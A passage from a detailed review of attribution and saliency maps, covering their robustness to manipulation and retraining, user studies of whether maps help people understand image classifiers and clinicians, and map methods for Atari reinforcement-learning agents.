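Smoothing doesn't have to make a map less faithful. Yeh and colleagues found that SmoothGrad reduced the gradient's max-sensitivity on MNIST from 0.86 to 0.23, and its infidelity (the error in predicting how the output responds to changes) from 4.12 to 1.84. For gradient times input on ImageNet, max-sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59, while infidelity hardly changed. But a smoothed map describes a smoothed version of the network. At (1.01, 1), for instance, the smoothed map gives b almost half the importance, although lowering b doesn't change the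 original network's output.

### Is the map fragile, or the network?

Ghorbani and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks don't show that the methods are broken. They attribute the change in the map to the network, whose sensitivity to tiny changes differs between the original and the altered image. The gradient measures that sensitivity correctly for both images.

Buono, Mashhadi and colleagues (2025), in *On the Incongruencies of Visual Explanations and Their Robustness*, extend this argument to the network's internal processing. They argue that networks have redundant ways of reaching the same output and may switch between them after a small change. A map that correctly recorded the switch would then get a lower stability score. This is possible even when the output stays nearly constant.

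The argument is a good defence of the gradient as a measure of sensitivity, but it doesn't help explain what the prediction was based on. It is hard to believe that the network recognised the truck by the cloud, or the manipulated picture by the letters in its map. Covering the cloud and the truck in turn would test more directly what the network relied on.

### Changing the network but not its predictions

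A developer can also alter the network so that its maps mislead people on unaltered images. In *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, Heo, Joo and Moon (2019) fine-tuned three ImageNet networks to produce misleading maps. In one case, they made a ResNet-50's Grad-CAM maps highlight the border of the picture. By their criterion, this worked for 97.3% of 10,000 test images, while accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 74.2%. Grad-CAM could be manipulated in this way even though it had passed the randomization test.

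The extra training might have changed which pixels the network relied on, so Heo and colleagues checked a DenseNet whose Grad-CAM maps they had manipulated to hide the most important pixels. When they altered pixels in the order given by the original map, the outputs of the original and manipulated networks changed almost identically. Using the manipulated map's order affected both networks less than using a random order. The manipulated network therefore still used much the same regions as before, and its map was wrong about them. Unfamiliar pictures can distort removal tests, but that is less of a concern here because both networks received the same alterations.

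This is the best evidence against the defence that the network's reasoning had changed, although it covers only one network and one kind of manipulation. Some manipulations would be easy to notice. Training the ResNet-50 to fool Grad-CAM in this way fooled LRP on only 0.8% of images, so a user who compared the two maps would usually have seen a conflict. SmoothGrad was harder to fool, since producing convincing false maps lowered top-five accuracy by about 10%.

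*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) proves that such manipulation is possible in principle for any classifier whose data vary in far fewer directions than there are input values. Photographs probably meet this condition, because most random combinations of pixels don't look like photographs. Training determines how the classifier behaves on realistic images but hardly constrains it elsewhere. Another classifier can therefore give the same outputs on all the data and have almost any gradient map we choose. If the data vary in d directions and an image has D values, the mean squared difference from the chosen map, suitably scaled, is at most d/D.

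Their simplest example is a bank that scores loan applicants with weights of 0.9 for gender and 0.1 for income. Suppose the bank adds taxes paid as a third input. Taxes are always 0.4 times income, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, and adding 1,000 times this quantity to the score changes no decision. But the weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, and gender now looks unimportant.

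The gradient is technically right about the new classifier, whose output would change sharply for an applicant whose taxes didn't match their income. No such applicant exists, though, and the decisions about real applicants depend on gender as much as before. Anders and colleagues therefore propose keeping only the part of the map that lies along directions in which real data vary. In this example, that gives about 0.9, 0.086 and 0.034 for both classifiers. For photographs, researchers must first estimate those directions, and a poor estimate makes the corrected map unreliable.

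### Retraining from another random seed

Two training runs of the same network on the same data differ if they start from different random weights or see the images in a different order. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, tested how much this affects the maps. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of two networks had produced a map, and defined consistency as:

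consistency = 1 − average of 2 × |classifier's accuracy − 0.5|

A consistency of 1 means the classifier could only guess, and 0 means it was always right. For networks trained to detect oedema (fluid build-up) in chest X-rays, consistency was 0.33 with SHAP and 0.17 with Integrated Gradients. A small convolutional network for MNIST scored only 0.07 with SHAP, although every version was about 99% accurate.

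This measure is very strict. If one pixel always had a slightly higher score in one network than in the other, consistency would be zero even if the maps looked the same to a person. The low scores therefore show that the maps differed systematically, but a radiologist might still have read them the same way.

Watson and colleagues argue that the maps differ because the retrained networks themselves differ. A support vector machine, an older kind of model whose training is much less random, scored 0.94 with SHAP on MNIST, which suggests that SHAP gives similar maps when the models are similar. They also found that the convolutional layers of retrained networks differed considerably, even when the final layers were alike, so the differing maps may accurately reflect differences between the networks.

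Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) got more stable results with Grad-CAM in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*. They used six pretrained networks to predict how authentic people would find AI-generated images, and trained each network's final layers ten times with different seeds and training images. The average correlation between maps from the same architecture was 0.99 for four architectures, 0.85 for EfficientNetB3 and 0.78 for DenseNet161. But the earlier layers were frozen, so every version of a network had the same feature maps. Full retraining would probably change the Grad-CAM maps more.

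Agreement between architectures was much weaker. It was low to moderate for Grad-CAM and close to zero for a masking method, except between the two VGG networks. Those two also had some of the most stable Grad-CAM maps, but their predictions followed image quality and contained almost no further information about authenticity. A network can therefore produce stable maps without having learned the intended task.

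Averages over many images may be more stable than single maps. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) acknowledges that maps vary with the seed, but finds that its correlations between different models' importance values for image regions stay stable for two architectures.

Some methods give different maps for the same image and network. Meaningful Perturbation, which searches for a mask that changes the prediction, can start from a random mask. *SAM* (2020) found that the resulting map depended on this starting point, though less so for networks trained to resist adversarial changes. The network's computation on the image is the same each time, so the variation must come from the method.

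### No ranking can suit every equally good model

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that some of the instability under retraining is unavoidable. They used the proof-checking language Lean to verify their theorem that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear (strongly correlated with one another). A faithful ranking has the same order as the model's own attributions, and a stable one doesn't change when the model is retrained. "Complete" here means that the ranking has no ties, not that the attributions sum to the output.

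Suppose two features, a and b, are always equal. One model uses only a and another uses only b, and both make the same predictions. A stable ranking must put the features in the same order for both models. Whichever feature it puts first, it is wrong about the model that uses the other. The general theorem requires only that some equally good models rank the features in opposite orders.

Caraker and colleagues suggest averaging the attributions of many models and listing interchangeable features as tied. They report that the order of two features changes in less than 1% of cases when they average at least 25 models.

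The theorem concerns global rankings, which give each feature one importance for the whole model, and most of the paper's tests used tabular data. A global ranking of pixels makes little sense, since the same pixel shows different things in different photographs. The argument still applies to a single image if one good network identifies a bird by its head and another by its tail. An average over both networks would be stable and would show that either part can be enough, but it would not show anyone using or auditing one of the networks which part that network relies on.

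## Do people understand a model better with a map?

A map can be faithful to a model and still be useless if people can't read it, so researchers also run experiments with users. Some test whether people can predict what a model will do with a new image, others test whether people can spot its mistakes, and many only ask whether they find the map convincing. Success at one is weak evidence of success at another, because people can find a map convincing without learning anything about the model.

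### Predicting the model

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each photograph, participants could study 12 similar pictures and the network's answers, half of which were wrong. Half the participants also saw LRP maps for those 12 pictures. Nobody saw a map for the photograph they were making a prediction about, so the maps could help only if people learned something general from them.

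Participants predicted the network's output correctly 60.7% of the time with maps and 55.1% without them, a difference that is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045). Both scores are low, since a person who always predicted a detection would have scored 71%. The network detected the animal in ten of the 14 photographs, including four false detections.

Participants did worst on the photographs the network got wrong. With maps, they answered correctly for 43.8% of the photographs where the network missed the animal and 49.2% of those where it detected one that wasn't there. Participants in all groups overestimated the network, expecting it to be right 67% of the time when it was right for only six of the 14 photographs. The team warns against firm conclusions about each kind of error because it didn't fully balance the order of the photographs.

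The maps did change what people noticed. Participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to. Of the features named by people with maps, 84% were things a map can highlight, such as ears and legs, compared with 55% for people without maps. People without maps mentioned colour and background more often. This difference may point to a drawback of maps, because lighting or contrast can affect a network's answer but has no single location to highlight.

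Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran larger experiments with 1,150 crowd workers, about 240 of whom passed the screening for each of three tasks. Participants studied five images with the network's predictions and maps, then predicted its answers for seven new images without maps. They did this three times. The usefulness ratio compares their accuracy with that of people who trained without maps:

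usefulness = accuracy after training with maps / accuracy after training without maps

In the first task, for example, people who trained with Grad-CAM were right 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time in the three rounds, while people without maps were right 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% of the time. Dividing the first group's accuracy by the second's gives ratios of 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, which average 1.34. A ratio of 1 would mean the maps made no difference.

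The tasks required people to learn different things:

- Huskies and wolves: the network relied on the background, such as snow or grass. It was wrong about half of the images, so knowing the animals didn't help.
- Leaves: the network distinguished two plant families that people can't tell apart by shape. Participants had to learn from details such as veins and edges which family it would choose.
- Foxes: an ImageNet network often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and participants had to predict its choice. Half of the images were again ones it got wrong.

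| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Control map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The control map highlights whatever stands out in the picture and doesn't use the network. It didn't help in any task, so the gains on huskies and wolves can't come merely from giving people something extra to look at. Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved people's predictions on that task, and the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients did so on leaves.

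The ratios are lower on leaves partly because of how they are calculated. People without maps were already right 70–79% of the time, so even perfect predictions would have scored only about 1.33, compared with about 1.63 on huskies and wolves. The best maps therefore achieved about 40% of the possible improvement on leaves and a little over half on huskies and wolves.

Maps didn't help people on the fox task, even though people without maps were right only about 60% of the time and had room to improve. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because the highlighted parts of the two species look too similar. Across the three tasks, maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. This fits Rudin's objection that maps can look the same for different classes.

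That probably isn't the whole explanation, because CRAFT's concepts didn't help people with the foxes either. With only three tasks, it is also hard to separate the effect of similarity from the other differences between them.

### Spotting the model's errors

A person can check a prediction without being able to predict the model in general. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, asked 320 lay people to decide whether a classifier's label for a photograph was right. Everyone saw the label and the classifier's confidence in it. Most groups also saw one of four aids:

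- a Grad-CAM map
- an Extremal Perturbation map, which searches for small regions that keep the class score high
- a map of the most conspicuous object, from a program that ignores the classifier
- the three training images of the predicted class that were most similar to the photograph.

| Aid | Correct decisions on ImageNet | Correct decisions on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 61.7% |
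| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the similar images were significantly more useful than Grad-CAM, which was hardly better than no aid. If a classifier labels a bee-eater "lorikeet", three pictures of lorikeets make the mistake easy to see because the two birds have different colours, whereas a heat map would probably just highlight the bee-eater.

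Nguyen and colleagues conclude that visual explanations hurt people's accuracy on dog breeds. This is true of Extremal Perturbation and the similar images, as people were significantly less accurate with either than with no aid. People were also slightly less accurate with Grad-CAM, but that difference could be due to chance.

The results also depend on the choice of test images. The classifier mislabeled two thirds of them, and the researchers had altered half of those almost invisibly to fool it. Most of the aids made people more willing to accept the classifier's labels, which leads to more mistakes when most labels are wrong.

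When the results for unaltered dog photographs are weighted by how common each kind is, however, people shown similar images made the right decision 82.9% of the time. A simple rule that accepted any label above a confidence threshold was right 81.1% of the time, more often than people with maps or people with no aid. So lay people's main problem with ordinary dog photographs was overruling the classifier on the wrong ones, whether or not they had a map.

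*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) removed the class names so that people had to rely on the explanations. It included 19 studies with 50 crowd workers each. In one type of task, participants saw four possible predictions for an image, each with its own map, and chose the one they thought was correct. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| Grad-CAM maps | Birds | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
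| Chose the correct class when the network was right | 71.2% | 51.2% |
| Chose the correct class when the network was wrong | 26.4% | 30.0% |
| Identified the network's own choice when it was wrong | 53.6% | 35.6% |

When the network misidentified a bird, participants could identify the species it had chosen about half the time, but they found the correct species no more often than by guessing. The maps gave them some information about which class the network favoured, but almost none about whether that class was correct.

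### Reading which part mattered

The caption experiment in the TCAV paper gave people a task that seems easier. Fifty crowd workers used maps from Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad to judge whether the picture or the caption mattered more to a network. Each worker was assigned one of two networks, one trained with captions that always matched the picture and the other with captions that never did. For each class and method, the worker saw four images with their maps, then rated how important the picture and the caption were on separate ten-point scales.

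The workers correctly identified whether the caption or the picture was more important 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one of the two methods led people to the correct answer, the other did not. One possible reason is that a caption is small and full of sharp edges, so it can stand out in a map even if the picture contributes more in total.

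This result suggests that people shouldn't trust their own sense of having understood a map, but it doesn't rule out that they can read one. People did learn from Grad-CAM maps that a network relied on snow, when they had 15 examples and the background and the animal were in clearly different places.

### Feeling convinced

Over-trust means accepting a model's answers more readily than its accuracy justifies. Kim and colleagues measured it in another HIVE task, in which participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With Grad-CAM, participants believed 72.4% of the correct predictions about birds and 67.2% of the wrong ones. On ImageNet, they believed 70.8% of the correct predictions and 55.2% of the wrong ones. Over-trust also occurred without heat maps. Participants believed 53.6% of the wrong predictions that came with explanations from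 ProtoPNet, the prototype network that Rudin recommended.

People believed many wrong predictions when they had an explanation, but these figures do not show that the explanation was the cause. The task had no group without explanations to compare against, because without class names that group would have had nothing to judge.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies from 52 publications. In several of these, maps increased people's agreement with a model without making their decisions more accurate. People tend to assume that a model is right if its map highlights an informative part of the image. In one study, such maps led participants to agree with the model whether it was right or wrong. A plausible map can therefore lead people to over-trust a model, even if the map is also faithful.

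People also value explanations more than their benefits seem to justify. HIVE's participants would choose a model without explanations only if it were more accurate than one with explanations, by 6.2% for a low-risk task and 10.9% for a high-risk one. After they learned how well they had done, their average rating of their own understanding fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5.

Some recent papers measure little more than whether people find the maps convincing or plausible. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether gradient maps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted it. *PulmoX-Net* reports that clinicians gave 100 heat maps for chest X-rays an average of 4.39 out of 5 for clinical plausibility. All 100 came from correct predictions, so the score can't show whether the maps would help a clinician notice an error.

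Other tests have right and wrong answers but still don't measure whether people understand the model. *MorphoSHAP* (2026) showed 43 people only the highlighted part of an image and asked them to name the object. It kept the visible area the same for every method, which makes the comparison fairer. But a faithful map would get a low score if the network relied on the background.

*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) comes closer to measuring understanding by testing whether people can identify the class from the map. It asked 200 people which of several objects in a picture a map was made for. However, the study excluded people who failed an attention check that used a map closely matching the object's outline, so it may have favoured participants who read maps as outlines.

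### Comparing the three kinds of measure

*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared people's opinions of saliency maps, their performance when using them, and the maps' mathematical scores in one experiment. The 166 participants, mostly graduates in computing-related subjects, saw maps from Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they viewed three images with maps, then estimated the network's accuracy on that class and predicted which of six further images it would classify correctly.

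| | Grad-CAM | Guided backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimating accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Mathematical measures on which it scored best, out of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Trust and satisfaction didn't differ significantly between the groups. The Grad-CAM group estimated accuracy significantly better than both other groups and made significantly fewer wrong predictions than the LIME group. Guided backpropagation had the best mathematical scores, including for deletion, although its maps of ordinary photographs can look nearly the same for an untrained network as for a trained one.

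The differences in performance are small, and the study had no group without maps, so it doesn't show that any of the maps helped. Participants were also overconfident. After the instructions and two practice rounds, 96% agreed that they understood well how to evaluate a classifier with the maps. They then got more than a third of their predictions wrong, compared with the half they could expect to get wrong by guessing.

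Colin and colleagues also found that deletion scores didn't predict how useful maps were. In the two tasks where maps helped, the least useful methods were among the best on deletion. Six methods and two tasks are too few to show that faithfulness makes maps less useful, but these results give reason to doubt that a better deletion score means a more helpful map.

A map's score for locating the object is also a poor guide to how much the map helps people. Nguyen and colleagues found correlations of −0.12 to 0.22 between these scores and the accuracy of people's decisions. Kim and colleagues found almost no correlation between Grad-CAM's scores and people's confidence in a prediction.

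Kares and colleagues also looked within each method for links between metric scores and accuracy estimates, and the results were mixed. Better deletion scores went with better estimates for guided backpropagation and LIME, but better insertion scores went with worse estimates for LIME. Each analysis covered only 12 classes, so a few unusual classes could have produced these patterns.

A mathematical score can measure a map's faithfulness correctly even if it doesn't predict how well people do with the map. A faithful map may be too detailed to read, or may show something irrelevant to the task. A developer who wants to help users therefore needs to test the maps with them rather than rely on these scores.

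### When maps help

Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared giving people a map with giving them none. Of these, 26 reported benefits, 33 null effects and 14 harm. The counts total more than 47 because one study can report different effects in different conditions. They don't show how large the effects were, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of people's performance. Differences between tasks are more informative than these totals.

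| What people had to do | Did maps help? |
|---|---|
| Detect a bias or fault in the model | Usually |
| Learn how a model tells similar classes apart | Yes, on the leaf task |
| Understand why a model confuses similar classes | No |
| Classify everyday objects | Only compared with chance |
| Classify difficult images, including medical scans | Usually not |
| Learn to classify similar classes, with maps as feedback | Yes |

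Müller attributes this pattern to the information in a map, which can help people who need to know where to look but can't help much if the difficulty is interpreting what is there. For example, maps didn't help people estimate a person's age from a photograph, probably because they already knew to look at the wrinkles but couldn't turn them into a number. The explanation is convincing, but Müller developed the categories from the same studies that they explain, and several rows of the table are based on only two or three publications.

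Whether maps help more when the model is right or wrong depends on the task. People judging the model tend to benefit more from maps when it is wrong, because a highlight in a strange place reveals a problem. Maps help people classify images themselves only when the model is right, because the highlights direct attention to the evidence behind its answer. In one medical experiment, maps improved diagnoses when the disease was present but led doctors to diagnose disease in normal images.

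In a hospital, a map that helps an auditor find a model's mistakes may also persuade a busy doctor to repeat them. Even the auditor benefits only if a mistake changes which parts of the image the map highlights. A network that confuses two kinds of fox may highlight the animal's face whether its answer is right or wrong.

In one study, people could easily classify highlighted segments when a single object defined the class, but found it harder when the class depended on the whole scene or on how objects were arranged. A kitchen, for example, may be hard to recognise from one highlighted segment.

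The quality of the map has mattered surprisingly little. In the study of age estimates, people did equally well with normal and deliberately distorted maps. They may have been ignoring the maps, in which case a more faithful map wouldn't have helped.

Professional developers in two interview studies considered maps valuable for debugging, but some settled on one problem after a few examples and didn't look for others. Plain maps did worse in 19 of the 25 studies that compared them with other explanations or with extended maps. Adding information about what the model had detected in the highlighted region helped in every study that tried it.

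### Objections to the experiments

Experiments on whether maps help people understand a model may underestimate what a specialist can learn. At least 62% of the studies in Müller's review used lay people, mostly crowd workers. Only 9% used experts in the subject of the images, and 6% used AI experts. Colin and colleagues paid each participant $1.40 for five to eight minutes of work. A developer, by contrast, can spend days with a model, compare maps for several classes and test a suspicion by changing the image.

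The little direct evidence suggests that expertise doesn't make maps much more useful in simple checking tasks. Nguyen and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The five who used Grad-CAM made the right decision 68.0% of the time, and the six who used similar images did so 76.7% of the time. The groups were tiny, but the experts with Grad-CAM didn't do much better than lay people.

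Another weakness is the use of tasks with only two possible answers. Someone who notices that snow means "wolf" can do well on such a task, but that rule would be of little use with 1,000 classes. Colin and colleagues reply that any problem can be turned into a choice between one class and all the others. This is true, but "all the others" is much harder to learn about than a single class such as "husky".

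Researchers also tend to fill their tests with images that the model gets wrong. This prevents participants from scoring well by assuming that the model is right, but the scores then don't show how often people would make mistakes in practice. As the dog photographs showed, a different mix of images can change which aid looks best.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise HIVE's questions, arguing that fine-grained ratings are unreliable because people interpret the options differently, and that crowd workers can't be expected to know the differences between 200 bird species. They also object that HIVE didn't show participants the similarity values that prototype networks use, and that it showed prototypes as rectangles, which can cover more than the region the network responded to.

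These are reasonable objections to HIVE's results for prototype networks, the subject of the paper that raises them. They weaken the Grad-CAM results less, because the tasks with four maps required a choice rather than a rating, and HIVE used unfamiliar birds so that people would have to rely on the explanations. A bigger limitation for heat maps is that real users, unlike HIVE's participants, see the class name and can compare it with the picture. HIVE therefore tests what the map alone conveys, not how well a person with a map would do at work.

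### Clinicians

Doctors are among the most common intended users of these maps, so studies with doctors should carry more weight than studies with crowd workers. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations. Attribution maps often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effects on decisions and on the tendency to defer to the AI were less clear. In several studies, explanations based on examples or concepts improved both opinions and performance.

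*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes an exception to that pattern, an experiment by Prinster and colleagues in which radiologists did better with explanations that pointed to image features than with explanations based on prototypes. They also became more receptive to the AI's advice, largely without realizing it. The paper also notes that clinicians may express scepticism about AI advice and still follow it, so a trust questionnaire can miss over-trust.

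Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence "methodologically fragile" and treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, for example, reports a positive result from only three radiologists. They read 912 CT images without Grad-CAM and then again with it. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and their reading time fell by about 25%.

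The radiologists had already seen every image once, which alone could have made them faster and more accurate. The maps also showed where the network had found something, so the gain may have come from the AI's detection rather than from an explanation. A fairer comparison would give one group the AI's prediction and another group the prediction plus a map. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* used this design to study the diagnosis of genetic syndromes from photographs of faces.

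Online studies of clinicians also have practical limits. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, radiographers and students read X-rays on their own devices and saw one image at a time. In a clinic, they would have proper screens and could compare all the images from an examination. They were less accurate than the researchers expected, which makes it harder to know whether the AI's feedback would affect normal work in the same way.

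Maps don't always make clinicians trust a model. In *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025), seven clinicians examined maps from a model that diagnosed a muscle disease. They complained that the highlights were too broad and sometimes in the wrong place. Five said they fully distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust. Their distrust may have been justified, but they couldn't tell from the maps whether the model itself was poor or only its maps were.

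Researchers use maps much more often than they test them on users. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of AI for fetal ultrasound. Class activation maps appeared in 48 of them, but only four of the 78 reported evidence from users that explanations improved clinicians' decisions or helped them trust the AI to the right degree.

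## Do attribution maps explain agents trained by reinforcement learning?

Each map described so far explains one answer about one picture. Researchers also make maps for agents trained by reinforcement learning. These programs try actions, receive rewards, and learn to choose the actions that earn more reward. Most of this work uses Atari video games, where the agent receives the pixels on the screen and outputs joystick moves.

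An agent's network usually outputs a policy, which gives each action a probability, and a value, which estimates how much reward the agent will collect from now on. Some networks instead output a Q-value for each action, which is the total reward to expect after taking it. A Q-value depends both on how good the agent's situation is and on how the action compares with the others. Suppose "left" and "right" have Q-values of 10 and 9, and covering the score display lowers them to 5 and 4. The agent still prefers "left" by the same margin, so a map of the Q-value for "left" would highlight the display even though it had no influence on the move.

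Each action an agent takes also changes what it sees next, and people who watch a video of the maps tend to look for a plan, such as "aiming" or "luring the opponent". But each map only shows what affected the output on one frame. To establish that an agent has a plan, researchers have to find out what it does in other situations.

### Four kinds of map

The oldest maps for agents are Jacobian maps, which are plain gradients of the policy or value with respect to the pixels. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found these hard to read and blurred small regions of the screen instead. For a region centred on one pixel, the altered frame is

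I′ = I × (1 − M) + blurred I × M

where the mask M is close to 1 at the centre and fades to 0 further away. If z(I) is the list of logits for the actions and V(I) is the value, the region gets two scores:

policy score = ½ ‖z(I) − z(I′)‖²

value score = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

For example, if blurring the ball changes the logits of two actions from (2, 1) to (1, 1), the policy score is ½ × (1² + 0²) = 0.5. Squaring removes the sign, so the map can't show whether the ball counted for or against the action. Blurring also leaves a uniform area unchanged, so a plain wall scores zero even if the agent relies on its colour.

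Greydanus and colleagues tested the method on a cause they had planted themselves. They added "hint pixels" to the top of each frame that encoded the move an expert agent would probably make, then trained a network to copy the expert. A control network got random hints. Both networks played at or above human level, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. In all three games they tried, the first network's maps highlighted the hints and clearly differed from the control network's maps. This is good evidence that the maps can reveal a conspicuous shortcut, at least to someone who knows the hints are there.

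Their interpretation of a Pong agent is less secure. The agent often won with a shot that its opponent couldn't return, and the researchers first thought that it lured the opponent out of position. But the maps before the shot highlighted little except the agent's own paddle, "not even the ball", so the researchers concluded that the agent had memorised a precise series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent. However, the network had a memory of earlier frames and the method blurred only the latest one, so the agent may have been using the ball's earlier positions. Changing the opponent's behaviour would have tested the conclusion directly.

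Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, score whole objects. Their software finds each object on the screen by comparing it with stored pictures, paints over it with the background colour, and computes

object score = Q(s, a) − Q(s without the object, a)

where s is the current state and a is the chosen action. A positive score marks a "good" object, such as a pellet that Pac-Man can eat, and a negative score marks a "bad" one, such as a ghost. This keeps the sign, but it has the problem with Q-values described above.

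SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), which Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, introduced, tries to isolate the effect on the chosen action. It first turns the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and measures how far the chosen action's probability falls when a feature is removed. Call this fall Δp. It then measures how much the relative preferences among the other actions change, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero if they stay the same. The score is the harmonic mean of Δp and K:

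K = 1 / (1 + D)

SARFA score = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Puri and colleagues illustrate the idea with a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a bishop to trap two black pieces. The white queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move worse. Removing a certain black pawn makes a different bishop move the better choice. A knight is part of the reason for the move, because it protects one of the white pieces involved.

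The made-up numbers below show how the three scores treat such pieces. The agent has three moves, with a Q-value of 1.1 for the chosen move and 0 for each of the other two. The blur method's policy score uses the Q-values as logits.

| Piece removed | Effect on the Q-values | Policy score | Object score | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | All three fall by 3 | 13.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Knight | Only the chosen move falls, by 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.57 |
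| Pawn | Only one other move rises, by 2.4 | 2.9 | 0 | 0.51 |

SARFA correctly gives the queen a negligible score, while both older scores rank it first. But SARFA hardly separates the pawn from the knight, because a rise in any other move's value lowers the chosen move's probability, and K only partly corrects for this. The penalty can be larger when there are more moves. It is also debatable whether the pawn should score low, since it is a good answer to the question of why the agent chose this move over the other one.

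### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers were using these maps. Of 90 papers, 11 used maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour and contained 46 such claims in total. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of what the agent was doing, but only three came with further evidence.

One of those three involved a simple test. From the maps, researchers suspected that a Pac-Man agent was memorising positions, so they placed an extra pellet next to a route it had followed in training. The agent left the pellet uneaten and repeated its old moves. Other claims were hard to test. One paper stated that an agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, but it is unclear what observation could disprove this.

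Atrey and colleagues recommend writing each claim in a fixed form that names the objects the map highlights, what the agent has supposedly learned about them, and the resulting behaviour. A researcher can then change the objects and check what happens. They also argue for changing the game's state rather than its pixels, because blurring a patch produces a screen the game could never show, while moving an enemy in the game's code produces an ordinary one. They used Toybox, a set of rewritten Atari games that allow such changes, and made Jacobian, blur and object maps for agents trained on two games.

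The first claim concerned Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, and the ball then bounces around behind the wall and scores quickly. The maps highlighted the tunnel, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the highlight should have followed the tunnel when the team shifted the bricks sideways, but instead it became weaker when they moved in one direction and stronger when they moved in the other. Mirroring the bricks, with or without the ball and paddle, didn't produce a mirrored map either.

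This shows that either the agent doesn't treat all tunnels alike or the map is wrong, and in both cases the original highlight didn't justify the claim. The reported results cover the highlight but not where the agent sent the ball, so they don't show which is true. If the agent stopped aiming at the tunnel once it was moved, the map was faithful and only the interpretation of it was wrong, but if the agent kept aiming there, the map missed something.

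The second claim came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The maps highlighted the displayed score almost as strongly as the player, so the agent might have been using the score to track its progress along its usual route. Atrey and colleagues changed the score display in four ways: resetting it to zero every few steps, replacing it with random numbers, freezing it, or making it count down from 3,000.

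All four changes lowered the agent's reward, by different amounts, but the highlight on the score stayed close to its original level. With object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in the highlight was between 0.041 and 0.274, so the highlight explained at most about 8% of the variation in reward. The paper describes all but one of these weak correlations as insignificant, although its appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The correlations were between 0.26 and 0.29 for the Jacobian maps and slightly negative for the blur maps.

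Atrey and colleagues correctly conclude that an agent's behaviour can't be inferred from the maps, but this doesn't make the maps unfaithful. If an action's logit is 2 × score, its gradient with respect to the score is always 2, even though the agent's action may change as the score changes. The drop in reward supports the map's highlighting of the score display because it shows that the agent used the display, although the map couldn't show how.

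The third claim was that the agent watches for nearby enemies, since the maps seemed to highlight enemies more as they approached. Over 1,000 frames of Amidar, object maps showed no consistent link between an enemy's distance and how strongly it was highlighted. Blur maps showed a weak one, with correlations of −0.19 to −0.32 for the five enemies. The team then moved enemies closer or further away. The correlations were then between −0.06 and 0.04 with object maps, and blur maps showed a significant link for only one enemy, at −0.13. The weak link in ordinary play therefore probably came mostly from something else that changed as enemies approached.

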